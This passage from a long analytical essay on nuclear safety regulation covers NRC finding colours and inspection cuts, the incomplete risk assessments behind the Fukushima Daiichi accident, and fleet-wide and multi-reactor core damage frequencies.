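A Red failing therefore raises CDF by more than the NRC's target for the whole plant. The NRC grades failings in security, radiation protection or emergency planning by other criteria, because these failings often don't affect the chance of core damage.

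Suppose poor maintenance leaves a pump unable to start for 30 days. During that time, the plant's CDF is higher by 2.8 in 10,000 per year. Averaged over the year, the increase is about 2.3 in 100,000 (0.00028 × 30 ÷ 365), so the finding is Yellow. A one-day outage of the same pump would be Green, a ten-day outage White and a five-month outage Red.

The length of the failure is often uncertain. If the pump passed a test 30 days before it failed one, the fault could have appeared at any time in between. An owner can get a White finding by persuading the NRC that the fault appeared only ten days before the failed test, or by showing that operators could have started a substitute pump two times out of three. Either argument reduces the result by a factor of three, which is small compared with the uncertainty in many PRAs.

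### From a colour to a shutdown

The NRC combines the colours in a five-column table called the Action Matrix. A plant in Column 1 gets only the baseline inspections that every plant receives. One White finding moves it to Column 2, and inspectors return to check that the owner has found and fixed the cause. A Yellow finding moves it to Column 3 and a Red finding to Column 4, where the inspections are larger and more senior NRC managers take part. The NRC does not let a plant in Column 5 operate. It puts a plant there only if it judges the plant's overall performance unacceptable, and no colour leads to that automatically.

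Few plants fall into the table's lower categories. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of the 95 reactors in the top category for 2025 and the other five in the second.

Several White findings could once move a plant much further. In remarks printed by Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), a speaker pointed out that Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, had been in Column 4 from September 2015 until early 2019 because of three White findings, with no Yellow or Red ones. The White findings led the NRC to look more closely, and its inspectors found major problems. Together, three White findings can add at most 3 in 100,000 to CDF, an increase that would be Yellow if it came from a single finding. At Pilgrim, the findings were more useful as signs of a badly run plant than as measurements of risk.

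### A disputed failure at Sequoyah

In 2023 an emergency diesel generator failed at Sequoyah, a two-reactor plant in Tennessee. Diesel generators run the safety pumps when a plant loses power from the grid. The NRC preliminarily judged the finding to be more serious than Green.

After reviewing the owner's evaluation, the NRC decided there had been no performance deficiency. The owner's maintenance instructions and practices were inadequate, but the NRC could not directly attribute the failure to them. The finding became a minor violation with no colour.

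In a separate analysis, the NRC estimated that the failure had raised the chance of core damage by about 1 in 100,000 at Unit 1 and 5 in a million at Unit 2 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). If the NRC had blamed the owner, the Unit 2 increase would have meant a White finding, and the Unit 1 increase would have been on the border between White and Yellow.

The outcome at Sequoyah depended on the cause of the failure, not its risk. This makes sense if the colour is a grade for the owner, who may not be at fault when a part breaks, but people living near the plant face the same risk whatever the cause. The rule also gives owners a strong reason to contest the cause, because winning that argument removes the finding, while successfully contesting the risk may only lower its colour.

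### How close real events came to core damage

Hunter's figures come from the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which the NRC set up in 1979 in response to the Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study. Its analysts estimate how close real events came to core damage, whoever was at fault. For broken equipment, they calculate how much the failure raised the chance of core damage while it lasted, and count it as a precursor if the increase was at least one in a million. For an event such as a power cut, they calculate the chance of core damage given that the event happened. When South Texas Unit 1 lost power from the grid in July 2024, that chance was about 4 in a million.

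The threshold for events is higher at some plants. In March 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford, in Louisiana, shut down the reactor and cut off some of its outside power. The analysts estimated the chance of core damage at 6 in a million but did not count the fire as a precursor, because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

The programme identified ten precursors in 2024, six of which involved failures of emergency diesel generators or their ventilation. It identified 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period, and Hunter found no statistically significant trend in their overall rate. Two losses of grid power accounted for about 65 percent of the total calculated risk, so the number of precursors is a poor measure of their total risk. The number of diesel generator failures had risen, and the 16 in the last three years equalled the record set in 1990–1992.

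King describes the same programme more favourably, reporting that yearly precursors fell by about 60 percent over 25 years. Both accounts can be right if most of the improvement came before 2015. The last decade is the better guide to whether plants now need less inspection, and the rate in that period was low and steady under the old inspection programme.

In the last decade, 51 percent of the precursors came from findings above Green, compared with 69 percent in the ten years to 2016. Someone relying on the colours alone would therefore miss about half of the events that the NRC's analysts consider significant.

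### Bargaining, delay and Davis-Besse

A White finding brings extra inspections and bad publicity, so an owner has good reason to dispute the calculation behind it. Meserve's worry that owners would adjust their models applies here too. The NRC protects against this mainly by keeping its own risk model of each plant, separate from the owner's. The two sides still bargain over inputs such as how long a pump was broken, but the owner does not control the whole calculation.

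These disputes take time, though the NRC aims to settle the final colour within 255 days of identifying a problem. When it revised the process in 2005, it acknowledged that complexity, missing tools, a lack of expertise and high safety significance could cause delay. The most serious findings could therefore take the longest. In 2018 the NRC added a review board to plan difficult cases early, and it now expects staff to decide on the best information available. Owners must comply with safety requirements in the meantime, so a slow decision mainly delays the extra inspection. That delay matters most if the broken pump is a sign of wider problems.

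The most serious criticism is that a risk calculation is a poor measure of how well people run a plant. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, discovered that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the coolant. The leak had gone on for years, and the owner had repeated warnings from boric acid deposits on the lid.

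Analysts can estimate how likely the lining was to burst once someone has found such a cavity, but they have no comparable way to estimate how likely an owner is to ignore years of warnings. A careless organisation can also make many pieces of equipment less reliable at once, while a PRA usually takes their failure rates from past data. *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* cites Davis-Besse as one of several cases showing that individual owners can perform badly even in a mature industry.

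The NRC has other ways to look for these problems. Its inspectors check whether owners find and correct their own faults, and look for themes across several findings. The staff can also grade some findings on qualitative criteria. These checks cover an important source of risk. Hunter reports that the findings with a significant effect on precursor risk were most likely due to inadequate procedures and ineffective programmes for correcting faults.

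### Fewer inspections after the ADVANCE Act

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to identify improvements to its inspections, and an executive order of May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens on plant owners. In July 2025 the staff began checking the minimum number of items each inspection procedure allowed, instead of an average number.

In January 2026, the Commission changed the Action Matrix so that a White finding no longer counts if the owner identified the problem itself, and several White findings no longer add up to Column 3 (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The first change is reasonable, since penalising owners for finding their own faults could discourage them from looking. The second removes the kind of warning that Pilgrim's three White findings gave, because a plant with the same findings would now stay in Column 2.

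In February King proposed cutting baseline inspections at a typical site by 38 percent, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year. He pointed out that yearly emergency shutdowns since 2020 were about half those in the programme's first five years, and that findings above Green had fallen by about 70 percent since 2015. He acknowledged that part of the fall in findings came from changes in how the NRC graded security findings. Crowell thought the paper's comparison with inspection hours in 2000 was somewhat misleading, because the hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. The proposed total is a little over half that peak.

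King also proposed that a deficiency should generally count as more than minor only if it had an actual impact. An error that reduced a pump's safety margin but left it able to work would now be minor, so it would not appear as a finding in the NRC's public reports. The staff expected this rule to make grading more consistent. They also listed drawbacks of cutting inspections, including that inspectors might miss some hidden faults and take longer to notice early signs of declining safety. At least one official formally disagreed with the new screening rule.

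The Commission approved the package on 25 March 2026 with some changes, listed in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). King had wanted to abolish the team inspection of how owners correct their faults, because it had produced no White findings in ten years. Crowell objected that the inspection's purpose was to check whether the owner's system worked. The Commission kept the inspection, but with a smaller team and every three years instead of every two.

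The Commission cut engineering inspections by more than the staff had asked. They had averaged 280 hours a year, and King had proposed 175. The Commission approved 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year, a cut of nearly 80 percent. Crowell had supported King's figure but opposed any further reduction until the NRC had reviewed the results. His position seems right to me, because engineering inspections are meant to find hidden design faults that may not show up in shutdowns or other routine indicators. In April the Commission also agreed to replace 8 of the 11 security inspection procedures.

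The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Nuclear News (*NRC adopts ROP updates*, 2026) that the changes "right-size our oversight program". The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* argues that inspections in some areas took many hours and produced few findings or safety benefits. This is a good reason to move hours elsewhere but a weaker reason to remove them, since owners may perform well partly because they expect an inspection.

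The staff plan to review the results by December 2028, and the Commission has said the staff can readjust the programme if safety declines significantly. The Commission also wants a later review of the combined effect of these cuts and other rule changes, including the licensing and oversight rules proposed in July 2026. A decline in safety could be hard to detect by 2028. The number of Green findings will probably fall simply because the threshold has risen. There are also only about seven precursors a year, so two years of data would barely be enough to distinguish a 50 percent increase from chance.

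## What the Fukushima risk assessments left out, 2011

Inspection colours and safety targets both depend on a plant's calculated CDF, which in turn depends on whether the PRA includes the accidents that matter. The PRAs for Fukushima Daiichi did not include tsunamis.

### The loss of power

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant's six reactors. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running on 11 March 2011 when an earthquake struck off the coast at 14:46. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee gives the earthquake's magnitude as 9.0. The three reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid, so the emergency diesel generators started.

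Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site to about 15.5 metres above the plant's sea-level datum. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was at 10 metres, and most of their generators, batteries and switchgear were low in the turbine buildings. Only one diesel generator, at Unit 6, kept running, and workers connected Unit 5 to it.

The order in which the power supplies failed made a large difference at Units 1 and 2. Unit 1 had a condenser that could remove decay heat without a pump as long as its valves stayed open. In *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), a committee of the US National Research Council (unrelated to the NRC) explains that the loss of battery power triggered a signal to close the valves while their motors still had power. Unit 2's valves stayed open, and a steam-driven pump cooled the core for more than two days.

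Unit 3 had battery power for longer. But according to the Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* (2012), its operators shut down one cooling system before another was ready, and the core received no water for more than six hours. All three cores suffered severe damage, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in three reactor buildings.

### What TEPCO had calculated

*The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (IAEA, 2015) lists the core damage frequencies from TEPCO's last safety reviews before the accident. The right-hand column gives the part of each frequency that came from a total loss of AC power, which the grid and the diesel generators supply.

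| Reactor | Review | CDF per year | Part from loss of all AC power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2010 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ (once in 26 million years) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ (once in 400 million years) |
| Unit 2 | 2001 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ (once in 10 million years) | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ (once in 23 million years) |
| Unit 3 | 2006 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ (once in 8 million years) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ (once in 48 million years) |

The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to its report on the accident, gives a higher figure for TEPCO's plants, about one in a million per reactor-year at full power. Even that is a hundred times lower than INSAG's target for existing plants.

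Loss of power looked so unlikely partly because the analysts assumed a 95 percent chance of restoring grid power within half an hour. They also assumed that a reactor without power could draw it from a neighbouring reactor. Both assumptions are reasonable if a single generator fails on an ordinary day, but a flood across the whole site makes both false at once.

The PRAs covered only failures that began inside the plant's own systems, one reactor at a time. They left out fires, earthquakes and floods of any kind, including tsunamis, which the analysts excluded without assessing whether the risk was negligible.

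Japanese rules allowed this. In 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government advisory body, declared that the risk from the country's reactors was already low enough, and recommended that plant owners voluntarily take further measures against severe accidents. In 2003 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then the regulator, left PRAs to the owners' discretion. It asked for earthquake PRAs in 2006, but TEPCO had not finished the one for Fukushima Daiichi by 2011.

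The plant's own records contained warning signs. In 1991 a corroded pipe at Unit 1 leaked seawater at 20 cubic metres an hour and flooded a diesel generator room. The IAEA argues that, after this leak, an analyst could not have put the frequency of flooding in the generator, battery and switchgear rooms below one in 1,000 per reactor-year. That figure is rough, since it is based on a single leak that reached one room, but it is more than 25,000 times the CDF that TEPCO reported for Unit 1. TEPCO's results were also at least a hundred times lower than the average for similar reactors elsewhere, and nobody investigated why.

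### The tsunami estimates

TEPCO studied tsunamis separately from its PRAs. The plant's original licence was based on a wave of 3.1 metres. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method based largely on past earthquakes. TEPCO used it to calculate a wave height of 5.7 metres, which it later revised to 6.1, and raised the plant's seawater pumps accordingly.

The historical record contained no large earthquake in the ocean trench directly off Fukushima. But according to TEPCO's own account, the government's earthquake research headquarters said in 2002 that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan. 失敗学会, a Japanese association that studies failures, reports that the headquarters put the chance at 20 percent within 30 years.

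In 2008 TEPCO ran a trial calculation of the tsunami that would hit the plant if an earthquake like one that struck further north in 1896 occurred off Fukushima. It estimated a height of 9.3 metres in front of Units 1 to 4 but 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, well above the 10-metre ground level. A second trial used a model of the Jogan tsunami of 869, which had left sand deposits far inland, and gave at most 9.2 metres, too low to flood the ground around the reactors.

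In 2009, TEPCO asked the civil engineers' society to review the earthquake models. TEPCO also surveyed the coast for old tsunami deposits, and in August 2010 it formed a working group on countermeasures. It built no interim protection, on the grounds that there was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima and that the society's method was the accepted standard. On 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, the company explained its estimates to NISA. The question was still "under consideration", according to a timeline TEPCO published in August 2011. NISA had not expected to receive a tsunami evaluation of the plant until as late as 2016.

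TEPCO later argued that the trial calculation was only for reference and that the real tsunami far exceeded anything predicted. The earthquake was indeed much larger than the one in the trial, and several sets of waves happened to arrive together and reinforce each other, which the standard method did not account for. But the trial had produced almost exactly the flood height that occurred, and any flood well above 10 metres would have reached the same equipment.

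Another company, the owner of the Tokai Daini plant further south, responded differently to a similar estimate. The standard method gave a wave of 4.9 metres there. Ibaraki Prefecture later published a scenario with 5.7 metres, and the owner raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres at the site. Raising the wall cost much less than protecting Fukushima Daiichi against 15.7 metres would have, but it shows that an owner could act before the scientists agreed.

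The government's Investigation Committee concluded that TEPCO and NISA had not prepared enough for tsunamis and severe accidents. NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's commission, went further and called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that could and should have been foreseen.

### Incompleteness

The range that analysts give for a core damage frequency (CDF) reflects only their uncertainty about inputs, such as how often a valve sticks. An accident missing from the event trees adds nothing to that range, however likely it is. This problem is called incompleteness, and better data on valves will not reduce it.

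Suppose a PRA gives a CDF of 1 in a million per year, and the analysts are 95 percent confident that the true value is below 1 in 100,000. But they left out a flood that occurs once in 1,000 years and disables every backup. The real CDF is then slightly over 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the estimate and a hundred times its upper bound. Halving the risk from everything in the PRA would lower the real CDF by only 0.05 percent.

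Even a small chance that an assessment has missed a hazard can add more to the mean CDF than all the hazards it includes. If the analysts think there is a 1 percent chance that such a flood is possible at their site, that adds 1 in 100,000 to the mean CDF (0.01 × 0.001), ten times the total they have calculated. For the missing flood to add no more than the 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ that TEPCO reported for Unit 1, they would have to be 99.996 percent sure that no such hazard existed, which is hard to justify for a plant on the Japanese coast.

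Claiming a very low CDF therefore partly means claiming that the list of accidents is complete, and the PRA contains little evidence that it is. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the parliamentary commission, told the National Research Council's committee that the difficulty was more in identifying unrecognised events that are not rare than in estimating rare ones.

### Whether the method or its use was at fault

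In the IAEA's view, nobody had carried out a proper PRA before the accident. It says that even a basic tsunami PRA would have given a CDF above INSAG's target of one in 10,000, and that large uncertainties are no reason to leave a hazard out. Another reading is that PRA itself failed, because it produced a figure of one in many millions for reactors whose cores later melted.

A rough calculation with the information available in 2008 supports that claim, not just hindsight. A 20 percent chance in 30 years means an earthquake about once every 130 years somewhere along the trench. The rupture in TEPCO's trial was 200 kilometres long, in a zone of roughly 800 kilometres, so about a quarter of these earthquakes would be off Fukushima, or one about every 500 years. If TEPCO had given the headquarters' view only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and had assumed that a flood above ground level would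 destroy the cores, the tsunami would still have added about 1 in 5,000 to the yearly CDF. That is twice INSAG's target and about 5,000 times the reported figure for Unit 1.

The answer depends on the weight given to the headquarters' view. If that view is given a 1 in 100 chance of being right, the tsunami adds 1 in 50,000 to the risk, which is below the target. An analyst who trusted only the Jogan model would have found no flooding. A PRA would have shown that the scientific dispute mattered more to the plant's risk than every pump and valve in it, even though it would not have settled the dispute. That is a strong argument for at least making the generator rooms watertight.

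TEPCO also said that no established method for a tsunami PRA existed. Japan had no formal guidance on such a method, but the company had tried a probabilistic tsunami analysis on its Fukushima sites in 2006. In the United States, Progress Energy had developed a tsunami PRA for a proposed plant in Florida by 2008, and in 2010 Pacific Gas and Electric produced a trial analysis of the tsunami hazard at Diablo Canyon in California.

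For the flood, the failure was mainly in how people used PRA. A proper PRA only had to include some tsunami higher than the plant's ground level. It did not have to predict a magnitude 9 earthquake, which Japanese scientists thought impossible in the Japan Trench.

The first reading is more persuasive about what happened after the flood. Few PRAs are detailed enough to show that a valve will close because one power supply fails a moment before another. For Unit 6, TEPCO's analysts put the chance that operators would fail to vent the containment at about 1 in 500, although the plant had no procedure for venting without power, compressed air or light. Including the tsunami in the assessment would not have corrected that estimate.

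The limited PRAs also did some harm because, according to the IAEA, they contributed to confidence that the plant was already very safe. Without a numerical risk estimate, TEPCO's managers might have been less sure, although the 1992 declaration suggests that the regulators' advisers would have been confident anyway.

The United States had a similar gap. American PRAs included some external hazards, but in 2014 only a few plants had a PRA that covered external floods, according to the National Research Council. A plant could therefore appear to meet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's CDF target without anyone having estimated its flood risk.

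### Reassessed hazards and portable equipment

The NRC responded in 2012 with three main measures. It asked owners to inspect their existing protection against earthquakes and floods, and to recalculate both hazards with current information. It also ordered them to prepare for an indefinite loss of the plant's permanent power supplies. The industry met this order with a programme called FLEX, under which plants keep portable pumps and generators and places to connect them.

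The backfit rule lets the NRC impose such an order without a cost test if adequate protection requires it. A cost test would have been a poor guide here because the calculated benefit of a portable pump depends on the same PRA. Suppose a pump would prevent every core melt for 20 years, each melt would expose the population to a million person-rem, and the NRC values each person-rem avoided at $5,200. With a CDF of 1 in a million per year, the pump is worth about $100,000. If the PRA also includes the flood that happens once in 1,000 years, the pump is worth about $100 million.

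Portable equipment is a sensible answer to incomplete risk assessments because it can help even when nobody foresaw what caused the loss of power. But its use rests on assumptions about the accident. The National Research Council's committee found that the plan for Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, assumed the plant's own batteries would survive, although those at Fukushima's Units 1 and 2 had not. The committee also warned that if portable pumps arrived too late to save the core, radiation could keep workers from reaching the connections.

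The committee also complained that the NRC's reviews were one-off exercises about two hazards. It wanted PRAs extended to other hazards, such as solar storms that could bring down the grid over a large region and tsunamis caused by undersea landslides off the American east coast, and it wanted owners to update the PRAs as evidence changed. According to *Fukushima accident underscores need for US to seek out new information about nuclear plant hazards* (2014), the committee's main lesson was that owners and regulators must actively look for new information about hazards and act on it.

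Japanese owners now include earthquakes and tsunamis in the PRAs they submit with their regular safety assessments, and they publish the results. The Nuclear Regulation Authority reviews the methods and plans to extend the PRAs to other external hazards, spent fuel and simultaneous accidents at several reactors as the methods mature. Waiting for better methods carries some danger, since TEPCO also gave the lack of an established method as a reason for leaving tsunamis out. A rough estimate with a wide range would at least show whether a hazard is large enough to need attention sooner.

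## Risk per reactor, per site and for the whole fleet, after 2011

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi within a few days, but nearly all core damage targets apply to a single reactor. A regulator who knows only that each reactor meets its target still has to work out how often to expect an accident across the whole country, and how likely several reactors at one site are to fail together.

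### From one reactor to the fleet

If every reactor had a CDF of one in 10,000 per year, the 94 American reactors would have a core damage accident about once every 106 years on average, and the world's 440 or so reactors would have one about every 23 years. Over 40 years, the expected number of accidents at the American reactors would be 0.376 (94 × 40 × 0.0001), and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.376), or 31 percent.

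| CDF of each reactor | 94 reactors: average interval | Chance of an accident in 40 years | 440 reactors: average interval | Chance of an accident in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 years | 98% | 2.3 years | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 106 years | 31% | 23 years | 83% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,060 years | 3.7% | 227 years | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,600 years | 0.4% | 2,270 years | 1.7% |

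In 1986 Commissioner Bernthal proposed that severe core damage accidents should happen no more than once a century in the United States. For 94 reactors, that works out to one in 9,400 per reactor-year, almost the same as the NRC's benchmark. If the fleet grew to 300 reactors, Bernthal's proposal would require a CDF of one in 30,000 per reactor-year, while the NRC's benchmark would allow an accident somewhere in the country every 33 years on average.

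The expected number of accidents is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) describes a French newspaper article that made this mistake two months after Fukushima. The article divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years, multiplied by 30 years and by the number of reactors, and reported a risk of nearly 50 percent for France and over 100 percent for Europe, which is impossible for a probability. The results are actually expected numbers of accidents, 0.5 for France and 1.2 for Europe, and the corresponding probabilities are 39 and 71 percent. Those are still high, so the main dispute is about the inputs, the four explosions and the 14,000 reactor-years.

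### Counting the accidents

After 2011 several researchers estimated the accident rate by dividing the number of accidents by the years of operation. NRC staff later compared some of these estimates, including those of Cochran, Kaiser, and Lelieveld and colleagues:

| Estimate | Accidents counted | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 11 damaged cores in 14,400 reactor-years, including early and experimental reactors | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
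| Cochran, 2011 | 3 cores at Fukushima in 1,900 reactor-years, for boiling water reactors with two older types of containment | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Cochran, 2012 | 6 cores in 15,400 reactor-years, without the questionable cases | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Kaiser, 2012 | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, each counted once | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2012 | Chernobyl and 3 cores at Fukushima in 14,500 reactor-years, adjusted downwards | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

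The staff also included estimates by Gallucci, who added near misses from the NRC's precursor programme. His estimates were 1 × 10⁻⁴ for inland American plants and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for coastal plants worldwide.

Much of the tenfold spread comes from what the researchers counted. Counting Fukushima as three events is right for estimating how many cores melt, but not how often accidents start, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. It also makes the result look more certain than it is, since the formula treats the three as independent evidence.

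The accident rate in the last row of the table is worse than it looks, because *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, 2012) counted only accidents at level 7, the top of the international scale, all of which released a great deal of radioactive material. The rate is therefore better compared with a release target than with a core damage target, and it is 20 times the American LERF figure of one in 100,000.

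In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) compared the observed numbers of core damage events and large releases with the expected numbers. They counted three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, whereas a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year implies about one. They counted two to four large releases, against an expected 0.1. They warned that such small numbers do not support broad conclusions.

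No power reactor is known to have melted down since 2011, and the world's reactors have now accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At the target frequency of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, two would be expected over that whole period. Three have happened, if Fukushima counts once and the early reactors are left out, and chance alone would produce three or more about a third of the time. The record is therefore compatible with the core damage target. It is much less compatible with a large release frequency of one per 100,000 reactor-years, which would produce two or more such releases, as at Chernobyl and Fukushima, less than 2 percent of the time. But Chernobyl was a Soviet design that nobody had shown to meet such a target, and LERF covers only early releases. The comparison shows how the world's reactors have performed, but it is a poor test of any one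 country's target.

### Four models of the same accidents

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque applied four statistical models to the same list of ten core melts between 1959 and 2011, counting Fukushima once. Five of them happened before 1970, when there were few reactors, so the estimated risk depends heavily on how a model treats old accidents.

| Model | Rate before Fukushima | Rate after Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
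| Constant rate | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Constant rate, combined with a PRA estimate | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Steadily falling rate | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Recent years count for more | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.95 × 10⁻³ |

The paper favors the last model because reactors change slowly, so a recent accident is better evidence about today's plants than one from 1961. But a single accident after a quiet period can greatly change the model's estimate. The abstract describes a tenfold increase, while the results show an increase of about 44 times. At the higher rate, the expected number of core melts worldwide in the following year was 0.8.

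The record since 2011 is also evidence against the constant-rate model. At 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ meltdowns per reactor-year, the model predicts about four in the roughly 6,000 reactor-years since then. There have been none, which would have only a 2 percent chance of happening at that rate. Reactors have probably become safer since the 1960s, though we cannot tell by how much from the accidents alone.

In the second model, an analyst combines a PRA with experience by treating the PRA as imaginary operating history, for instance one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, and adding the real history to it. With three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, the combined estimate is 4 in 30,000, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. An analyst who trusted a PRA result of one in 100,000 enough to count it as 100,000 reactor-years would get 4 in 120,000, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. The analyst has to state how much weight the PRA gets,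 because the method does not determine it.

### Estimating large accidents from small ones

Another way to deal with the small number of major accidents is to study smaller ones. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities of all kinds, including mines and fuel factories, and measured each by its cost. Accidents costing more than $20 million happened at a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, and the rate had dropped after Chernobyl.

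The costs of the accidents were more worrying, because after 1980 an accident ten times as costly was only about 3.5 times as rare. Farmer's limit line had required an accident ten times as large to be at least ten times as rare, although he measured size by iodine release. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60 percent of the total cost of all 174 events. The authors calculated from this pattern a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, their later analysis of 216 events, lengthened that period to between 60 and 150 years for 388 reactors.

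A 50 percent chance in 60 to 150 years corresponds to 1.2 to 3 in 100,000 per reactor-year. This is lower than most of the simple counts and not far above many regulators' release targets. The method draws on much more data, but it assumes that low-cost accidents at one kind of facility help predict very costly ones at another.

In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) estimated risk from near misses and generic PRA models. They attributed 95 percent of the risk to external factors, and thought new designs that dealt with these could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one in 300 years worldwide.

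### Whether past accidents predict present plants

George Apostolakis, an NRC commissioner and PRA specialist, thought regulators should give these accident rates little weight. In *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014), he argued that dividing accidents by reactor-years makes sense only if all the reactors are exchangeable, meaning that an analyst has no reason to expect a different accident rate from one than from another. One of his examples was the American presidency. Assassins killed four presidents in 211 years, a yearly risk of 1.9 percent, but nobody thinks a president with modern bodyguards runs that risk. Reactors also changed after each accident. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners bought portable pumps after Fukushima.

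The American record is one core damage accident in 3,839 reactor-years, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Apostolakis compared this with PRA results for 61 American reactors, which averaged 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, less than a fifth of the observed rate. The two figures are compatible because one accident gives little data. The range around the observed rate runs from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁴, which includes the PRA average. If the PRA average were the true rate, the chance of at least one accident in those 3,839 reactor-years would have been 1 in 6.

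He was right that a worldwide average is no use for deciding whether a particular plant needs a new pump. But his argument is a weaker defence of PRA results, because it could have been made just as well before each accident. In February 2011 a regulator could have dismissed Three Mile Island as irrelevant because reactors had changed so much since, but another accident still followed, from a different cause. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, also point out that PRAs assume owners obey the rules and analysts have overlooked nothing. A historical accident rate includes accidents caused by owners who broke the rules and by hazards that analysts overlooked.

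NRC staff were more moderate than Apostolakis. They rejected the use of worldwide rates in formal decisions but thought analysts should re-examine their methods if PRA results differed greatly from those rates.

*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) questions a different assumption, that the event that starts an accident is independent of the condition of the plant's protection at that moment, which was not true of the Fukushima tsunami.

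### Several reactors at one site

Independence matters even more when reactors share a site. Suppose four reactors each have a CDF of one in 10,000 per year. If they fail independently, the chance that two or more suffer core damage in the same year is about 6 in 100 million, because there are six pairs and each has a chance of 1 in 100 million. If all of the risk comes from a single hazard, such as a flood, that damages all four cores, the chance is one in 10,000, about 1,700 times higher.

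| Share of each reactor's CDF from a hazard that disables all four | At least one core damaged, per year | Two or more | Average number of damaged cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 percent | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |

All three rows have the same CDF per reactor and the same average number of damaged cores, but a shared hazard makes accidents rarer and larger. Even a 10 percent share makes a multi-reactor accident over 150 times more likely than it would be if the reactors were independent, so an analyst who leaves out a minor flood risk can badly underestimate how likely the site's worst accidents are.

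If cancer risk is proportional to dose, four simultaneous releases cause as many cancers on average as four separate ones. They can cause more early deaths, though, because 400 rem at once could be fatal, while someone who received 100 rem from each of four accidents decades apart would probably not die quickly from any of them. Simultaneous accidents also strain the site's staff and equipment. But a neighbouring reactor can help, as Unit 6's surviving generator did at Fukushima.

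Canada has a particular reason to study these accidents because most of its reactors are in groups of four or more that share part of their containment system. Its regulator expects PRAs to consider accidents at several reactors and in the spent fuel pools, but its numerical goals are still per reactor-year. Four reactors that each just met the limit of one large release in a million years could have a combined frequency of four in a million years.

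The IAEA's design standard requires each reactor on a site to have its own safety systems. In 2019 the agency published a method for multi-unit PRAs that distinguishes the frequency of damage to at least one core on the site from the frequency of damage to several. These are the second and third columns of the table above.

The NRC considered multi-unit risk while writing the 1986 policy, but the risk studies it sponsored then covered reactors one at a time. Its current Level 3 PRA project covers a whole site based on Vogtle Units 1 and 2 in Georgia, including their two connected spent fuel pools and the dry casks that hold older fuel. The analysts first modelled each source alone, then looked for hazards and equipment that linked them, and finally calculated the consequences of releases from several sources together. The NRC published a draft of the site-wide volume of *U.S. NRC Level 3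 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025) in August 2025.

### Small modular reactors

Small modular reactors make it harder to avoid choosing between measuring risk per reactor and per site, since one plant may have a dozen modules in a single building. If each module has a CDF of one in 100,000 per year, the plant could have a core damage accident as often as once in 8,300 years, compared with once in 100,000 years for a single conventional reactor with the same total power and CDF. However, each module holds about a twelfth as much radioactive material, so a typical accident would be smaller unless several modules failed together.

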